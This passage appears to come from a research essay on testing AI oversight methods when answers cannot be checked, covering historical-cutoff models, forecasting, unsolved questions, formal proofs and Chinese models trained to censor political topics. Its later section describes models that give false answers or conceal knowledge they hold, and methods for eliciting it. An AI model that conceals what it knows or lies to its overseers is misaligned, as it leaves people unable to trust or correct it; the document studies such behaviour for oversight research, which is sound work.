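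In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on about 54 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text came from books in Harvard's library. They removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions. They then taught the model to follow instructions using answers made up only of words from the old documents and a short list of common function words.

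Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained Talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. During later training, they used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its replies, and they acknowledge that this inevitably brings in modern influence.

Researchers look for leaks past the cutoff by measuring how improbable a text is to the model:

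bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / length of the text in bytes

For descriptions of historical events, this figure should rise after the cutoff. It does for both TypewriterLM and Talkie, but it stays flat for a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Luo and colleagues also asked the models about 1,744 events. Under their strict standard, an answer needed the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. Under the looser one, the year didn't matter.

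| Model (cutoff) | Events before the cutoff, strict / looser | Events after the cutoff, strict / looser |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, conversational version (1930) | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set (1913) | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM (1875) | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM showed no leakage, but it also recalled almost nothing it should have known, so its clean result means little. By the looser standard, TypewriterLM recalled 0.6% of the later events and 20.3% of the earlier ones. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate as legitimate ones, about 3% of the later events were in its training text. The true share could be higher, because an event that appears in only a few stray documents is less likely to be recalled, or lower, because a lucky guess can meet the looser standard.

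Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series. The library records dated each series by its first year, so later volumes got through the filter. Talkie has learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. The standard version of another historical model, GPT-1900, also includes some later data, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

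Searching a filtered corpus for the same signs the filter used reveals little about what the filter missed. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840. The first attempt dated some books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines, so it placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. A thorough clean-up removed nearly all the signs that the filter looked for, but a search for other signs found at least four whole books from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests of the model revealed this later material, and the model still assigned much lower probabilities to events after 1840 than to earlier ones, relative to a modern model.

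*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a Polish model, took this into account by testing 14 words from after 1918, such as "radar" and "nylon", that the model's filter had never used. These scored 4.0 bits per byte, compared with 0.9 for words from the period, and were as improbable to the model as the modern words that the filter had removed. This is good evidence that the cutoff mostly works, but it can't rule out a few stray documents, and one leaked article on relativity could spoil a test of whether a model can discover relativity.

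So far, these models have discovered very little. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article about Einstein-style breakthroughs, describes a model that Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. When Hla described the photoelectric effect to it, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But mostly it imitated the language of old physics without understanding the phenomena. Levine and colleagues gave models with a 1930 cutoff a few examples of computer programs and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some, but every correct program was a single line or a small change to one of the examples.

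Weak models are as serious a limitation here as in sandwiching. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that historical models were the best at giving high probability to authentic answers from the period, but couldn't compete with commercial models at writing answers. Telling a stronger model to forget later knowledge doesn't reliably remove it, as *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper adds that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff, so a comparison with a modern model also reflects differences in the quality and subjects of the training text.

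These projects test what a model can discover, but they don't yet test supervision. A dispute from the period would test that better. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, most geologists rejected the idea, and it won general acceptance only in the 1960s. Talkie's training data probably includes arguments on both sides. Experimenters could have two copies of it debate the question and see whether a judge sides with Wegener or with the geologists of the time. Most people today know the answer, so the judge would have to be another model with the same cutoff, or the dispute would have to be obscure.

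### Forecasts

The answer to a question about next month isn't in any training text, however carelessly the text was filtered. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives this reason for testing AI systems on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In an oversight experiment, two models could debate whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June, and a judge with no training in economics would give a probability. In June, the experimenters would compare that probability with what happened. Until then, nobody could tell which debater was right, so the judge would be in the same position as someone facing a truly uncheckable task.

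Most research so far has tested how well models forecast, not how well people can supervise them. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) uses 287 questions about past events, from finance to weather. When the agents could look up information, their scores rose by an average of 3.4 points, and the best agents matched the market consensus. Using past events lets every agent answer the same questions, but the answers already exist and could leak. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses outcomes as training labels once they are known. The improvement carried over to 293 questions that other people had written on Metaculus, a forecasting site.

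Outcomes are a noisy answer key. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) illustrates this with a case in which the best possible forecast is about 0.167, the chance of rolling a six, yet the outcome can only be 0 or 1. Researchers often use the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, for which lower is better. If an event has a true probability q and someone forecasts p, the average score is

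q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can reduce. For an event with a true probability of 50%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on average and one who says 60% scores 0.26. On a single question, the gap between their scores is 0.11 or −0.09, depending on the outcome. Experimenters would need about 400 independent questions before the average gap of 0.01 was twice its standard error. A supervision method could therefore improve judgments considerably without a typical set of questions showing it.

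Good forecasting questions are also hard to write. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that forecasting sites often have to cancel questions written by professionals or settle disputes about the outcome. The remaining questions tend to have a clear result within a reasonable time, but a question about whether a research program is heading in the right direction does not.

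### Questions that nobody has answered yet

Some questions have no set date by which they will be answered. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 such questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions and kept those at least two years old with many views and votes but no answers at all. AI models then removed questions that were vague, too easy or not objective, and human reviewers chose the final set.

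Scoring is difficult without an answer key. Nie and colleagues use AI models as "validators" that try to rule out wrong answers, and leave the remaining answers to human experts. They tested the validators on Humanity's Last Exam because its questions have known answers. As models improved, their ability to check answers rose faster than their ability to find them. This is encouraging, but the test is itself a stand-in experiment, and the audit by Ansari and colleagues showed how imperfect the exam's answer key is.

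The best model's answers passed the validators on 75 questions (15%), and human reviewers have confirmed that some were correct. The pass rate alone doesn't show how many, because even fairly good validators pass mostly wrong answers when right ones are rare. Suppose the model had really solved only 10 questions, and the validators accepted 90% of right answers and 13.5% of wrong ones. They would pass 9 right answers and 66 wrong ones, which also adds up to 75.

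Many of the questions may also be unanswered only because no suitable expert has tried. One of the filtering models estimated that experts had an average chance of 32% of solving the questions that passed this stage, so the set mixes questions that are hard for everyone with questions that few people have spent time on. Unlike forecasts, UQ includes questions that ask for proofs and explanations, which no event would ever settle, but somebody eventually has to recognize a correct answer.

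### Answers that a machine can settle

Chess engines play far better than any human, so they can judge moves that people can't. For positions with up to seven pieces, databases list the exact result of perfect play. Experimenters could have two models recommend different moves to an amateur, or even a grandmaster, and use an engine to check which advice was better. Burns and colleagues used chess puzzles with known best moves, but their supervisors were small models. Using people instead would show how human mistakes affect the result.

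Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, offers a similar check for much longer arguments, because a computer verifies every step. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's AI to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A few days later, Humphries (2026) observed in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* that Lean could verify the proof but human experts did not yet understand it.

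Formal proofs give stand-in experiments a rare opportunity to score answers that people can't check. In Carlsmith's physics example, by contrast, people can check every level of difficulty except the last, which nobody can score. Experimenters could write out a formal proof in ordinary mathematical language, make a copy with a subtle error, and ask mathematicians to pick the correct one with the help of a debate or some other method. The experimenters would know the answer from Lean even if no mathematician could work it out.

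Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as written in code, but a person still has to check that the code states the intended theorem. A failed proof doesn't show that a claim is false, so the answer key can mark a claim as wrong only if someone proves its negation.

The larger problem is that a task with a perfect checker doesn't need human supervision. Developers can train a model directly against the Lean proof checker or the result of a game, as they did for Go with AlphaGo Zero. The tasks that need supervision have no such checker, and people may misjudge them in different ways. An error in a proof is on a specific line, even if a mathematician misses it, while a flaw in a research plan may be something the plan omits.

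### Models that already hide what they know

Some oversight methods are meant for models that know the truth but don't report it. Researchers usually test these methods on models they have trained to lie or keep a secret. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, warn that such models may be poor substitutes because the planted behavior can be unusually easy to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues saw this problem with the detector that worked only on deliberately planted bad code.

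Casademunt and colleagues used Chinese models trained to censor political topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often make false claims or refuse to answer, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge. The experiment used 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts. The researchers took the facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and kept those that appeared in at least three of its 20 answers and that another model confirmed.

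The three methods that worked best were giving the model a plain text to continue instead of a chat, putting 16 truthful answers on unrelated topics in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China. Across ten answers to each question, the smaller of the two main models revealed 26% of the facts without any of these methods and 73% after the fine-tuning. The first two methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. None of the methods removed every false answer.

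Another method asks the model to write the user's next message, in the hope that this will reveal the secret. Earlier researchers had reported success with it on models trained to hide something, but it made the censored models' answers less honest. Testing it only on artificial secrets would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion.

The censored models can also judge their own honesty. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a model its own answers as if another model had written them, the model recognized false answers almost as accurately as GPT-4.1-mini did.

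In this design, the concealment was not created for the experiment, but the hidden facts are easy to find elsewhere. The researchers chose their prompts using ten extra questions whose facts they knew. Someone investigating a real secret would have to choose prompts using other topics and hope that they also worked on the secret. The researchers also preferred questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully to ones that it always refused. A model that never revealed the truth would be harder to study, because nobody could be sure that it knew the answer. Censorship is also a habit that developers trained into the model, and methods that break a habit might not work on a model that hides something to pursue its own goals.

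### Comparing the designs

| Design | Answers can't be in the training text | Answer key doesn't rest on expert opinion | Experts can't judge the answer unaided | Model hides knowledge without researchers training it to | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed field | If the removal is complete | No | No, specialists can | No | Texts kept out of training |
| Historical cutoff | If the filter is complete | Partly, since later science corrects the experts of the period | True of the experts of the period | No | Later research |
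| Forecasts | Yes, for future events | Yes | Yes, until the event | No | The event |
| Unsolved questions | Mostly, though someone may have solved them elsewhere | No | Partly | No | A later solution that people accept |
| Chess and formal proofs | For new theorems | Yes | Yes | No | A computer |
| Censored models | No, the model must have read them | No, it rests on other models | No | Yes | A model that doesn't censor the topic |

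Every design in the table eventually gets answers to its questions. This doesn't make the supervisor's position unrealistic, since the judge of a forecast can't know who is right before the event. But it rules out questions that will never be settled, such as how an AI system would behave in an emergency too dangerous to stage, and questions that have no right answer. If a method works on questions that get settled and fails on the others, none of these designs will reveal the failure.

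Within that limit, the designs are more useful together than separately. Suppose a developer thinks a method has a 50% chance of working on uncheckable tasks. The method has a 90% chance of passing any particular test if it works, and a 30% chance if it doesn't, because of a flaw in the test. One pass raises the developer's confidence to 75%. Two more passes on tests with the same flaw add almost nothing, since a method that passed once because of the flaw would probably do so again. If the three tests have unrelated flaws, three passes raise the developer's confidence to 96%.

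Forecasts, formal proofs and censored models come close to this, because a method that benefited from noisy outcomes in one test would get no help from them in the others. But all three can test a method only on questions that get settled. Suppose that one in ten of the methods that don't work fails only on questions that are never settled. These methods would pass every test as easily as a working one. Three passes would raise the developer's confidence to only 88%, and no number of further tests could raise it above 91%.
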